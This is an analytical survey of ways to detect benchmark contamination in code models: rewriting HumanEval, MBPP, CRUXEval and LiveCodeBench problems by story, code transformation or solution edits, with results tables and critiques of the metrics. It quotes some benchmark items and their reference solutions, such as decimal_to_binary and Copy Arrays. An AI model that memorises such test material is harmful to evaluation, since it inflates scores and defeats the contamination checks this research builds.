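EvoEval's verbose and concise sets change the wording of each HumanEval problem but not its subject, so a model that has memorised the benchmark could still recognise a problem about vowels or planets. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, ICML 2025) changes the subject as well. It can turn a problem about a bank account into one about social media without changing the correct program.

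The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a way of checking software when nobody knows the right output in advance. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2, but knows that the sine of π − 1.2 must be the same, and can check that the program gives the same result for both. Chen, Pusarla and Ray divide a programming problem into an algorithm and a story. Their equivalent of the sine rule is that a new story changes neither the correct program nor the difficulty. The generator can therefore reuse the seed's reference solution and hidden tests instead of writing new ones, which removes one source of error in EvoEval's method. It is harder to guarantee that the difficulty stays the same, and the interpretation of any drop in scores depends on this.

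### Four steps to a new story

The generator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays four roles. One seed from HumanEval asks for a function that splits a string of words, separated by commas or spaces, and returns an array of the words. It goes through these steps:

1. The scenario proposer builds a pool of settings. It starts with fields such as banking, healthcare and education, shows a few to the model as examples, and adds the model's suggestions until there are 50. A program then picks one at random, in this case a recommendation system.
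2. The context generator gives each input a meaning within that setting. Python functions often don't declare the types of their inputs, so a program first infers them from the values in the tests. The only input here is a string, and it becomes the text of a user's blog.
3. The prompt rewriter receives the seed, the setting and the meanings of the inputs, and writes a new description of one to three sentences. Its instructions are to keep the difficulty, the constraints and the method of solution.
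4. The validator asks the model two yes-or-no questions: whether the old and new descriptions mean the same, and whether the seed's reference solution solves the new problem. Unless both answers are yes, the process starts again.

In the new problem, the developer of a recommendation system must split users' posts into individual words. Such rewrites keep very little of the old text. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, the rewritten HumanEval problems score 0.17 against their seeds, while simple word replacement like ReCode's scores 0.82. But the new problem still contains the phrase "words separated by commas or spaces", because it is part of the specification. A short exercise consists mostly of specification, so a model may recognise it in any setting. A benchmark builder should also rename the function, since a header that still contains `below_zero` identifies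 the seed.

The story can introduce errors too. The new description asks for a function that handles both formats while "preserving each distinct word", and a careful model could take this as an instruction to drop repeated words, which the seed's solution keeps. Another seed returns the sum and the product of a list of numbers. In its new version, a bank computes "an aggregate financial risk score" by adding up an applicant's financial metrics and also multiplying them together, so a model might reasonably return one number instead of two. Claude can miss such problems and answer yes to both validation questions, although Chen, Pusarla and Ray put the share of consistent rewrites at 95% after a manual check.

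The rewriter's instructions also forbid example inputs and outputs in the description, and HumanEval statements normally contain them. Unless the builder puts the examples back, the tested model loses some help as well as the original story. When *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) removed only such examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass@10 fell from 96.2% to 93.3% on HumanEval and from 53.1% to 38.3% on LiveCodeBench.

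### Leaking a benchmark on purpose

Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to check whether a contamination test gives correct results. Chen, Pusarla and Ray therefore contaminated three small models themselves, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a benchmark. They did this separately for HumanEval and for a cleaned set of 427 MBPP problems, then measured pass@1 on the original and rewritten versions of both.

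On the original problems, a model's score rose steadily with the share of the benchmark it had trained on, while its score on the other benchmark hardly changed. On the rewritten problems, this training brought no such gain. DeepSeek-Coder was a partial exception, because training on 25% of a benchmark lowered its score. Chen, Pusarla and Ray suggest that it had already overfitted to the benchmark and that a little more training on it disrupted this. However, a quarter of HumanEval is only 41 problems, and fine-tuning on so few examples can damage a model for other reasons.

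They also propose a new score, DyPass@k, which is the chance that a model solves at least one of *k* different rewrites of the seed, with one attempt at each. Pass@k uses the same statement for all *k* attempts. Its formula still works for DyPass@k if *n* is the number of rewritten versions, each attempted once, and *c* is the number the model solves. The table shows both scores before and after the leak.

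| Model | pass@3 | pass@10 | DyPass@3 | DyPass@10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B after the leak | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after the leak | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Seven more attempts at the original problems raised the smaller model's score by half before the leak, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 after it. Recitation should produce this pattern, because a model that repeats one stored answer gains little from more attempts.

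The fall in DyPass is more surprising. The leaked answers are correct for the rewritten problems too, so a model that connected an answer with its task would have gained from the leak. These models seem to have tied each answer to a particular piece of text, and the training probably damaged their ability to do anything else. The experiment is therefore an extreme case. A large commercial model may have seen HumanEval problems in hundreds of tutorials, translations and forum posts, and could well recognise the task under a new story, recite the old solution and pass. A steady score after a story rewrite therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, whereas a recited answer should usually fail on EvoEval's *subtle* set.

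Milder contamination would also be hard to see. Chen, Pusarla and Ray compared the two scores for six released models that they had not contaminated, and every one did worse on DyPass@3 than on pass@3, by between 11% and 23%. They consider the two measures consistent for these models. But if the rewritten statements were as easy as the originals, DyPass should be the higher of the two. Suppose a model solves a randomly chosen version of a problem with probability *p*, which differs from version to version. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is on average larger when they share one version than when each has its own:

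$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right] \ge \left(\mathbb{E}[1-p]\right)^k$$

If a model always solves half the versions of a problem and never solves the other half, at least one of two attempts succeeds 50% of the time when both use the same random version, and 75% of the time when the versions are chosen independently. So the original statements must have been easier for these models than a typical rewrite. The models may have partly memorised HumanEval, or the stories may have been confusing. The contaminated Llama-3.2-1B's drop of 84% is easy to detect, but memorisation of one problem in ten could easily go unnoticed among ordinary drops of 11% to 23%.

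### Looking for outliers among released models

To allow for the effect of the rewriting itself, Chen, Pusarla and Ray compared models with one another. They tested twelve more released models, plotted each model's score on the seeds against its score on the rewrites, and fitted a straight line. If rewriting makes problems harder, it should do so for every model, and uncontaminated models should stay near the line. A contaminated model should fall further from the line, because its score on the seeds is too high for its score on the rewrites. The deliberately contaminated models did, and so did one released model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which fell outside the 95% confidence region on both HumanEval and MBPP. Chen, Pusarla and Ray conclude that it may be contaminated on both.

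This is better than looking only at the raw drop in score, but it can only identify a model that is more contaminated than its peers. If every model has memorised HumanEval equally well, the effect is built into the line and no model stands out from it.

A healthy model could also fall outside the band by chance. If the band should contain 95% of healthy models, the probability that at least one of 15 falls outside it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. A band that shows only the uncertainty of the line is narrower, so healthy models fall outside it more often. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell outside the band on both benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the two results aren't independent, because both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, and a model that does well on one will tend to do well on the other.

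There is also reason to doubt that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model, memorised the benchmarks. Chen, Pusarla and Ray also tested its instruction-tuned version and did not name it as an outlier. Alibaba made that version from the base model, so it would probably have kept much of any memory of the benchmarks. A base model may handle a terse HumanEval comment better than a paragraph about loan applicants, which could be overfitting to the benchmark's style instead of memorisation.

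On the other hand, contamination is quite possible. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba removed key evaluation sets from its training data by looking for shared runs of ten words, which would catch copies but miss many paraphrases. It would help to apply the same kind of rewrite to problems that appeared after Qwen's training. If Qwen's score fell just as much on those, memorisation could not explain the drop.

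### Older and newer problems on current models

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) come close to such a control in *Beyond Retrieval*, which uses rewritten LiveCodeBench problems in a benchmark of code search. OpenAI's o1 model changed the names, setting and vocabulary but left purely numerical tests alone, and people checked that the task was still the same. Two models then wrote one program in each of five programming languages for every original and rewritten problem. The problems fall into an older group of 167, from September 2024 to early January 2025, and a newer group of 175, from then until April 2025.

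| Model | Older, original | Older, rewritten | Newer, original | Newer, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 34.0% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.7% | 22.4% | 28.5% | 30.3% |

Claude lost 12.3 points on the older problems and gained nearly two on the newer ones. If the new stories had merely made the problems harder, it should have lost points on both. This difference is better evidence of recall than anything in the outlier test.

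Gemini's results are harder to explain, since it lost 8.6 points on the older problems and 6.5 on the newer ones. Xue and colleagues infer that its training data extend into the newer period, but Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, which would cover only the first few weeks of that period. Perhaps rewriting a problem lowers Gemini's score by six or seven points whether or not the original was in its training data. In that case, memorisation would explain only about two points of the drop on the older problems.

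The newer problems are not entirely new to Claude either. Anthropic describes the model's knowledge as reliable up to January 2025, but its training data run to July, after the last of these contests. The older problems had had longer to spread across the internet. Xue and colleagues also mention that some programs may have passed the original problems only because the tests were weak, and that checking the tests during rewriting removed these lucky passes. This seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it would have to affect Claude on the older problems and hardly at all on the newer ones.

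The scores are oddly low for such strong models, perhaps partly because of the prompt. It includes an instruction to call `main()` at the bottom of the file, whatever the language, but in C++ a bare call outside a function doesn't compile. One of Claude's published failures ends with this line. The original and rewritten problems use the same prompt, so comparing them can still be valid, but the scores depend partly on whether a model ignored a bad instruction.

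A new story can also raise scores. Jang and colleagues rewrite problems as stories to help models solve them. For open models, Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses a type of algorithm and a fitting genre, then retells the problem as a narrative that covers the task, its constraints and the examples. With ten attempts per problem, the average score of eight open models rose from 26.4% to 32.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 19.0% to 28.6% on Codeforces problems. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval rose from 89.5% to 93.3%.

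These gains don't come from the story alone. The narrator has already picked an algorithm, which may act as a hint, and five of the ten attempts also include the original statement. Using ten different prompts also adds useful variety, as it does in DyPass. Still, Jang and colleagues found that narratives in an unsuitable genre did markedly worse, so the choice of story matters even when the algorithm stays the same. Over a whole benchmark, such effects may largely cancel out. When Chen, Pusarla and Ray generated ten complete sets of rewrites, the scores varied little from set to set. But this only shows that the stories' average effect is stable, and that effect could still be to lower scores.

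### Changing the code a model has to read

In some benchmarks, the model has to predict what a program returns or translate the program into another programming language. For these benchmarks, a tester has to disguise code instead of prose. This is easier to do safely, because the tester can use fixed rules to rewrite code without changing its behaviour.

Guan and colleagues use five such rules. Two rename the variables, either in sequence (`var1`, `var2`) or with random letters. The others replace a constant such as 5 with an expression such as `7 - 2`, turn `for` loops into `while` loops or the reverse, or add a condition that is always true, such as `(8 > 6) or (8 < 6)`. They applied the rules to several benchmarks, including CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions whose output the model must predict. One function takes a list of lists, called `lists`, and returns the first inner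 list, `[395, 666, 7, 4]`. GPT-4o mini predicted this output correctly, but answered `395` when the variable was renamed `var1`.

The example is not typical. Across CRUXEval, sequential renaming lowered GPT-4o mini's score by only 1.8 points, from 53.6% to 51.8%. Rewriting constants appeared to lower scores far more, by 19.1 points for both GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.

However, Guan and colleagues compare scores on different sets of functions. The original score covers all 800, but only 306 contain a `for` loop to convert and only 455 contain a suitable constant. DeepSeek V3 scored 65.8% on the full set and 58.0% on the functions with converted loops. If it had scored 58% on the original versions of those 306 functions and 71% on the other 494, its overall score would still have been 65.8% and the conversion would have had no effect. This is plausible, because loops are hard to trace without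 running the code. The same explanation for the 19-point drop with rewritten constants would require DeepSeek V3 to solve 91% of the functions without a suitable constant, so rewriting constants probably does lower the score, by an unknown amount. Renaming applies to 785 functions, which makes its small effect the most reliable of these results.

Guan and colleagues also simulated a leak by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on CRUXEval for 20 passes, which roughly tripled its score on the original benchmark. The training gave almost no advantage on programs with converted loops, rewritten constants and renamed variables. Other combinations of rewriting rules removed less of the advantage, so some of what the model had memorised still helped it on the rewritten programs.

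*CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code. A single change was too weak, as StarCoder still completed 94.3% of tasks correctly after one. CodeMorph therefore applies up to 15 changes in a row, from a list of 26 that includes renaming variables, splitting conditions, moving part of a function into a new one and inserting code that never runs. After each change, a program checks that the code compiles, and at least two of three other language models must classify its behaviour as unchanged. A selection algorithm then favours the kinds of change that have most reduced similarity to the original, and the process stops early if similarity falls to 0.2.

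StarCoder's training data are public, so Rao and colleagues could choose 100 files that it had certainly seen, 20 in each of five languages. They removed one, three or five lines from the original and rewritten versions, asked StarCoder to fill the gaps, and had people judge the results. Accuracy was 24.67% lower on the rewritten versions on average, and 45% lower for single lines of Python. These appear to be percentage points, since they correspond exactly to 74 fewer successes out of 300 and 9 fewer out of 20.

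StarCoder is known to have seen these files, so memorisation is a plausible explanation for the drop, but the experiment has no unseen files for comparison. Code full of unused functions and dead loops is also harder to complete, and the selection algorithm moves the code steadily further from anything a programmer would write. Added complexity can evidently cause a large drop too. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) presents *GeneBench*, a method that transforms benchmark programs to make them more complex, and models did 23.6% worse on average at predicting outputs after the transformation.

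Results for current models vary widely. *SCRBench* (2026) applies up to five transformations to MBPP programs and tests whether models can identify which ones changed the behaviour. The strongest models stay accurate as the transformations accumulate. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found drops of at most 6.7 points on whole repositories. But *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) found a very large drop for GPT-5.2 on CRUXEval. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.2% on the original programs. When common but irrelevant names replaced the variable names, Gemini scored 98.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. With structural changes, such as converted loops and dead code, Gemini scored 95.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 76.4%.

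This kind of drop can depend on the prompt, so it may not mean that the model had memorised the answers, though it looks that way. When Spiess and colleagues kept the programs the same and changed only their inputs, GPT-5.2 also fell, from 99.1% to 79.6%. They then told the model to keep track of types and to consider that the code might raise an error. With this prompt, it scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, it now wrongly predicted an error. The rest of the loss on the original inputs is unexplained.

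GPT-5.2 may be able to recall the published answers only when it sees the published prompt. Alternatively, about 76% may be its normal score with this study's settings, and the original prompt may have suited it unusually well. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, scored 93.9% with the renamed variables, which suggests that something other than ability lowered GPT-5.2's score. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, so the two models may have done different amounts of reasoning before they answered. Running the original problems with a second, equally reasonable prompt takes little work, and here it produced the same 23-point drop without any rewriting.

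## Changing one step of the solution

The reverse of a story rewrite is to keep the problem looking familiar but change one step of the solution, so that a memorised program gives wrong answers. EvoEval's *subtle* set works this way, but GPT-4 started by editing the problem statement, and at least one of its edits left the old solution correct. Later researchers start by editing the program instead.

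*DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science problems from the question site Stack Overflow, was an early example. OpenAI's Codex-002 lost 3.4% on rewrites that kept the reference solution and 9.0% on those that changed it. The gap suggests that recall had helped the model, although the new solutions may also have been harder to work out.

Researchers have tried the same design outside programming. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) reports that models often apply a memorised technique to an altered mathematics problem without checking that it still fits. Showing them the original problem and its solution could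 make this worse, so a model can wrongly reuse a solution from its prompt as well as one it has memorised.

### Editing the program first

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, a paper they revised in October 2026, rewrote two whole benchmarks. MBPP+ has 378 MBPP problems with about 35 times as many tests, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, many of which use Python libraries. The generator is GPT-5, and the procedure has four steps:

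1. GPT-5 changes one element of the logic in the reference solution, such as a condition, a constant or a library function. The function still takes the same inputs.
2. GPT-5 writes a new statement that describes the edited program.
3. For MBPP+, a program runs the edited solution on the old test inputs and records the new expected outputs. BigCodeBench tasks get new tests that follow that benchmark's guidelines.
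4. A language model and human annotators rate whether the statement matches the solution and whether the difficulty is unchanged. Rejected problems go back to the generator.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that one round of three kinds of rewrite on both benchmarks costs $450, or about ten cents per problem.

One MBPP+ seed asks for a decimal number as a binary string. The edited version asks for the same string in reverse order:

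```python
# Seed
def decimal_to_binary(n):
    return bin(n).replace("0b", "")

# Edited version
def decimal_to_binary_rev(n):
    return bin(n)[2:][::-1]
```

For 8, the correct answer changes from "1000" to "0001". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved the seed and failed the edited version. The model may have reproduced the old answer, but the new reference solution also has a fault. In Python, `bin(-5)` gives `-0b101`. The old solution removes the `0b` and returns `-101`, while the new one removes the first two characters and reverses the rest, returning `101b`, which isn't a binary number. If any of the reused inputs is negative, a sensible program fails the test. GPT-5's review of this pair listed specifying non-negative integers in the problem statement as an optional change.

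Reused test inputs can also fail to reveal the change. Another seed problem checks whether every item in a list equals a given value, and its edited version ignores capitalisation. The example test compares four colours with "blue", and both programs return `False`. A benchmark builder should run the seed's solution on the new tests and discard any rewrite whose tests it passes.

The expected outputs have to change as well. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) inverted the goals of some LiveCodeBench problems. One of these problems kept its old tests, so a model could pass only by ignoring the change.

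Annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench rewrites at the first attempt. They judged 91% of the MBPP+ rewrites about as hard as their seeds, 5% easier and 4% harder. For BigCodeBench, they judged 79% about as hard, 10% easier and 11% harder. This is good evidence against a general shift towards harder problems. But the annotators rated the statements and solutions, not the tests, and a flawed test can fail a correct program even when the statement and solution agree.

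### The Harmful Memorization Index

Programmers reuse familiar code all the time, and a model that does so correctly has done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "harmful memorization" for a model that fails to adapt to a changed task and writes something close to the old solution. Their Harmful Memorization Index (HMI) multiplies a measure of similarity by the relative drop in accuracy:

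$$\text{HMI} = S \times \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{rewritten}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{seed}}}\right)$$

Here *S* is the mean similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's programs for the rewritten problems and the seeds' reference solutions. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and *S* is 0.6. The relative drop is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, so the index is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If accuracy rises, the index is zero.

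For a single problem with one attempt at each version, the drop is either complete or absent. The per-problem index is then

$$h_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if the model solves the seed and fails the rewrite}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *sᵢ* is the similarity of the failed program to the old solution. This version can separate cases that the benchmark-wide index treats as equal. Take the model above, which solves 60 of 100 rewritten problems and fails 40. If its failed programs have a similarity of 0.9 and its successful ones 0.4, the mean is 0.6. If the failed ones have 0.3 and the successful ones 0.8, the mean is again 0.6. The index is 0.15 either way, but only in the former case do the failures look like the old solutions.

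A relative drop is also unstable when a model solves few seeds. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models only if they solve at least 50 seeds and at least 10% of the benchmark. This rule excludes the smallest Qwen model on BigCodeBench because it solved only 9.5%, but one of the paper's tables still lists an index of 0.1740 for it.

### Results by model size and kind of edit

The table shows pass@1 for six instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. For the "reworded" columns, the generator rephrased the seed's statement and left the solution and tests unchanged. These columns control for the effect of machine-written wording.

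| Model | MBPP+ seed | MBPP+ reworded | MBPP+ edited | BigCodeBench seed | BigCodeBench reworded | BigCodeBench edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | 40.2% | 41.8% | 29.4% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| 1.5B | 57.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 9.6% |
| 3B | 62.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 16.5% |
| 7B | 68.5% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 19.6% |
| 14B | 70.4% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 38.9% | 36.6% | 24.6% |
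| 32B | 75.1% | 75.9% | 77.2% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% |

Rewording slightly raised every model's score on MBPP+, perhaps because some of the original statements are vague. On BigCodeBench, excluding the smallest model, scores fell by a relative average of 5.4% after rewording and 45.9% after editing. Measured from the reworded scores, the drop after editing is still about 43%, so GPT-5's wording is not the main cause. However, the reworded problems keep the original solutions and tests, so this control can't detect mistakes in those written for the edited problems. This matters more for BigCodeBench, where the tests are new as well as the solutions.

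On MBPP+ the index falls from 0.0722 for the 0.5B model to 0.0113 for the 14B model and 0.0000 for the 32B model, which did better on the edited problems than on the seeds. Larger models do not necessarily memorise less, however. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of the open model OLMo-3 in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. The 32B version reproduced the logic of functions in its training data in restructured code 20–70% more often than the 7B version.

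Dividing the published index by the relative drop gives a mean similarity of 0.27 for both the 0.5B and the 14B model. The larger model's programs resemble the old solutions just as much, but more of them are correct. The fall in the index between these two models therefore comes entirely from the accuracy scores.

Model size helps much less on BigCodeBench, where the 32B model still lost 39% of its score. At 14B, the version of Qwen with extra training on code also had a higher index than the general version (0.0313 against 0.0113 on MBPP+, and 0.1237 against 0.0841 on BigCodeBench). Overfitting from the extra training would explain the difference, though the index alone can't establish that as the cause.

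Zhang and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types. Four of them have at least 50 problems on both benchmarks, and the table gives the relative drops for the general instruction-tuned models.

| Kind of edit | Example | MBPP+, 0.5B | MBPP+, 14B | BigCodeBench, 14B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constraint change | Use every second item in a range | 38.2% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Data transformation | Take logarithms first | 34.5% | 7.3% | 45.1% |
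| Logic reversal | Maximum becomes minimum | 33.3% | 0.0% | 36.4% |
| Component swap | Standard deviation becomes variance | 8.7% | 5.1% | 30.0% |

On MBPP+, the 14B model solved 80.9% of the reversed problems, up from 72.1% of their seeds. A model that relies on recall should have done worse on the reversals, because the problem hardly changes but the old program does the opposite of what is needed. The 14B model's score fell most on constraint changes, which often introduce an unusual condition. It seems to be struggling with harder requirements more than reciting remembered solutions, although the annotators found few of the rewrites harder. On BigCodeBench, the same model's score fell by 36.4% on reversals, but that is a drop from 22 solved problems to 14.

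### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also tested how further training affects the index. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the benchmark's reference solutions. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and receives a reward of 1 for each program that passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained on four-fifths of the problems and kept the rest for testing. Both methods improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the original problems, SFT more than PPO, but they had very different effects on the index.

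| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean similarity to old solutions | Relative accuracy drop | HMI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.192 | 37.3% | 0.0717 |
| After SFT | 0.409 | 44.4% | 0.1816 |
| After PPO | 0.222 | 36.0% | 0.0801 |

SFT multiplied the index by 2.5, mostly because similarity more than doubled. The model can't have learned the solutions to the test problems from the fine-tuning data, because those problems weren't in it. It probably learned the style of the reference solutions, which would make its programs look more like any of them, old or new. That would be overfitting to the benchmark without memorising these particular answers. PPO doesn't reward resemblance to the reference solution, which would explain why similarity rose so little with PPO. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen models, but they don't claim that PPO is better in general.

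In an earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-4o as the generator, the team tested recitation more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MBPP+ seeds and tested it on edited versions of those seeds. They then compared its programs with the old and new reference solutions using syntax trees, which represent the structure of a program. Before training, the programs were slightly closer to the new solutions (0.169) than to the old ones (0.133). After 120 passes through the data, the model was clearly writing the old programs for the new problems, with a similarity of 0.683 to the old solutions and only 0.266 to the new ones.

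Its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 72.6% on the seeds and fell from 42.0% to 30.1% on the edited versions. However, accuracy also fell from 35.1% to 10.5% on validation problems outside the training data, so the training had damaged the model's general ability. Given that drop, 30.1% on the edited versions is surprisingly high. Perhaps the model could still adapt some of the solutions it had learned, or some of them passed the new tests unchanged.

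The earlier version also shows how a model can get a better memorisation score by becoming worse at the seeds. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to prefer the new solutions to the old ones. Its score on the memorisation measure they used at the time fell from 0.100 to 0.022 (lower is better). Its accuracy on the edited problems rose only from 44.2% to 48.2%, while its accuracy on the seeds fell from 61.5% to 46.5%.

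### What similarity adds to a drop in accuracy

A drop in accuracy shows only that the model fails more often. Comparing its code with the old solution can help to show how it fails, since a program that still follows the old solution is a different kind of failure from one that crashes or attempts something unrelated. But a nearly correct answer to a nearly identical problem will also resemble the old solution. For example, one MBPP+ rewrite changes the formula for decagonal numbers, 4*n*² − 3*n*, to the one for dodecagonal numbers, 5*n*² − 4*n*. The correct new program differs from the old one in two constants, and a program with an arithmetic mistake might too.

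Zhang and colleagues' own example of memorisation has this problem. The seed asks for the area of a rectangle from its two sides, and the edited version gives the perimeter and one side. With a perimeter of 10 and a side of 2, the other side is 3 and the area is 6. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B subtracted twice the known side from the perimeter but didn't halve the result, which gives an area of 12. The old solution doesn't contain that calculation, so this is an ordinary mistake in algebra. Two fine-tuned versions of the model multiplied the perimeter by the side and got 20, as the old program would.

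The earlier version's comparison with both reference solutions is therefore more informative than the final index, which uses only the old solution. If a failed program is much closer to the old solution than to the new one, it is less likely to be a near miss. Even then, the old solution may be what any programmer would write for that kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues state that the index does not establish whether a problem or its solution was in the training data.

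Meeus and colleagues try to separate memory from common practice by using a reference model, which is as similar as possible to the tested model but was not trained on the same code. They gave OLMo-3-32B the openings of Python functions from one part of its training data, and it completed 1.6% of them almost word for word. The reference model, a checkpoint saved before that part of the training, already did so for 1.2%. Without this comparison, most of the matches would have looked memorised from the new data. Textual similarity can also miss recalled code. When Meeus and colleagues ran the generated functions to find those that behaved like the training code, they found that textual similarity had missed over 90% of these functions.

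Running a failed answer against the old problem is a more precise check than comparing code. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) did this for a related task, in which eight models wrote tests for short programs. One program reads *n* strings and counts the distinct ones. A one-line change made it ignore the last string, but GPT-5.2 still wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected output of 10, when the changed program prints 9. Across all such changes, 23,977 tests failed on the changed programs, and 23,737 of these passed on the originals and ran the part of the code that had been changed.

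That is strong evidence that the models were describing the old behaviour, but weaker evidence that they remembered it. The rest of the program also suggests what it was meant to do, and a model may have treated the change as a bug. Such a clean pattern is hard to reconcile with the fall in the average pass rate, from 100% to 78.9%, when Haroon and colleagues made edits that left a program's behaviour unchanged. If ordinary mistakes caused those failures, they should also have caused more than 1% of the failures after edits that did change behaviour. Perhaps many of the test suites for the programs with unchanged behaviour didn't run at all.

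A benchmark builder can adapt this check by running each failed program on the seed's hidden tests. On the rectangle problem, the program that multiplies its two inputs would pass the old tests, and the one that omits the halving step would fail them. A pass shows that the model solved the old problem instead of the new one, but a model that misread the new statement could make the same mistake without having seen the seed before.

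## Making solved problems harder

Changing one step of a solution can reveal that a model is recalling the original, but it leaves an easy problem about as easy as before, so a saturated benchmark stays saturated. LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems by Jain and colleagues, is now saturated. The testing firm Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and the top three scores on the firm's list in September 2026 were between 89.48% and 90.52%. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make old problems hard enough to separate the leading models again. Because these rewrites are meant to lower scores, a lower score is much weaker evidence of memorisation.

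### Why a harder statement may not be a harder problem

The obvious method is to ask a language model for a harder version of the problem statement, as EvoEval did for its *difficult* set. One LiveCodeBench seed, "Copy Arrays", shows what can go wrong. It gives a list of numbers and a lower and upper bound for each position. The task is to count the lists that stay within the bounds and have the same differences between neighbouring numbers as the original. For 1, 2, 3, 4 with the bounds 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the answer is 2, because the original list and 2, 3, 4, 5 both qualify. Every valid copy is the original with the same number *d* added to each element. Each position limits *d* to a range, and the program only has to find where the ranges overlap.

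A generator might make this "harder" by requiring the first number to be even. The statement gets longer, but the program still finds the same overlap and then counts the even starting values. According to the *BenchEvolver* project page, methods that write a new statement first often produce such surface variants.

Asking for harder problems does have some effect. *InfoSynth* (2026) reports that most models scored 8–15% lower on "hard" mutations of MBPP than on the originals, although the new problems clustered around fewer topics. Contest problems are more difficult to rewrite because the generator may be unable to solve the seed problem, let alone a harder version. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which generates training data, notes that GPT-4o often failed to write valid new problems when given only the seed's statement. The prompt therefore also includes the seed's reference solution.

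### Editing the solution first

*BenchEvolver* has the generator rewrite the reference solution before any new problem statement exists. The generator is instructed to find one substantial change that makes the old algorithm insufficient, instead of adding many small requirements.

For "Copy Arrays", the generator replaced the differences between neighbours with their XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. A valid copy still depends only on its first number *x*, but the permitted values of *x* no longer form a continuous range. For example, *x* XOR 2 lies between 1 and 2 when *x* is 0 or 3, but not when it is 1 or 2. Intersecting one range per position therefore gives wrong answers, and a solution has to work through the binary digits of *x*. With the same list and bounds as before, the answer changes from 2 to 1.

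The *BenchEvolver* project page reports that the tested models solved the seed problem in all eight attempts and the new problem in four of eight. Two models made four attempts each, so both may have solved the new problem half the time, or one may have solved it every time and the other never.

Working backwards also helps a model to write problems that it finds hard to solve. The generator starts with a technique and writes a statement that doesn't mention it, while the solver has to discover which technique applies. The whole procedure is a loop:

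1. The proposer, a language model, receives a problem with its reference solution, a record of earlier attempts and a description of the errors that the target models have made. It edits the solution and writes a statement and test inputs to match. A program runs the new solution to obtain the expected outputs. By default there are 18 hidden tests, from small inputs to very large ones.
2. Two further checks use only the statement. A model writes a brute-force solver, a slow program that tries every possibility, and a model also works out the outputs of the public examples without seeing any code. If these disagree with each other or with the reference solution, the generator repairs whichever part seems to be at fault. It gets three repairs before the problem is out.
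3. The brute-force solver then runs on as many hidden tests as it can finish, and any disagreement with the reference solution leads to another repair from the same budget.
4. Each model on a target panel makes four attempts. The new problem must be at least one difficulty level above the original seed, and no easier than the version it came from.
5. A judge model rejects near-duplicates and problems that are hard for a bad reason, such as misleading wording.
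6. An accepted problem becomes the starting point for the next round. The memory records what worked and why other attempts failed. A second memory, shared across all the seeds, lists ideas already in use so that the generator doesn't apply the same one everywhere.

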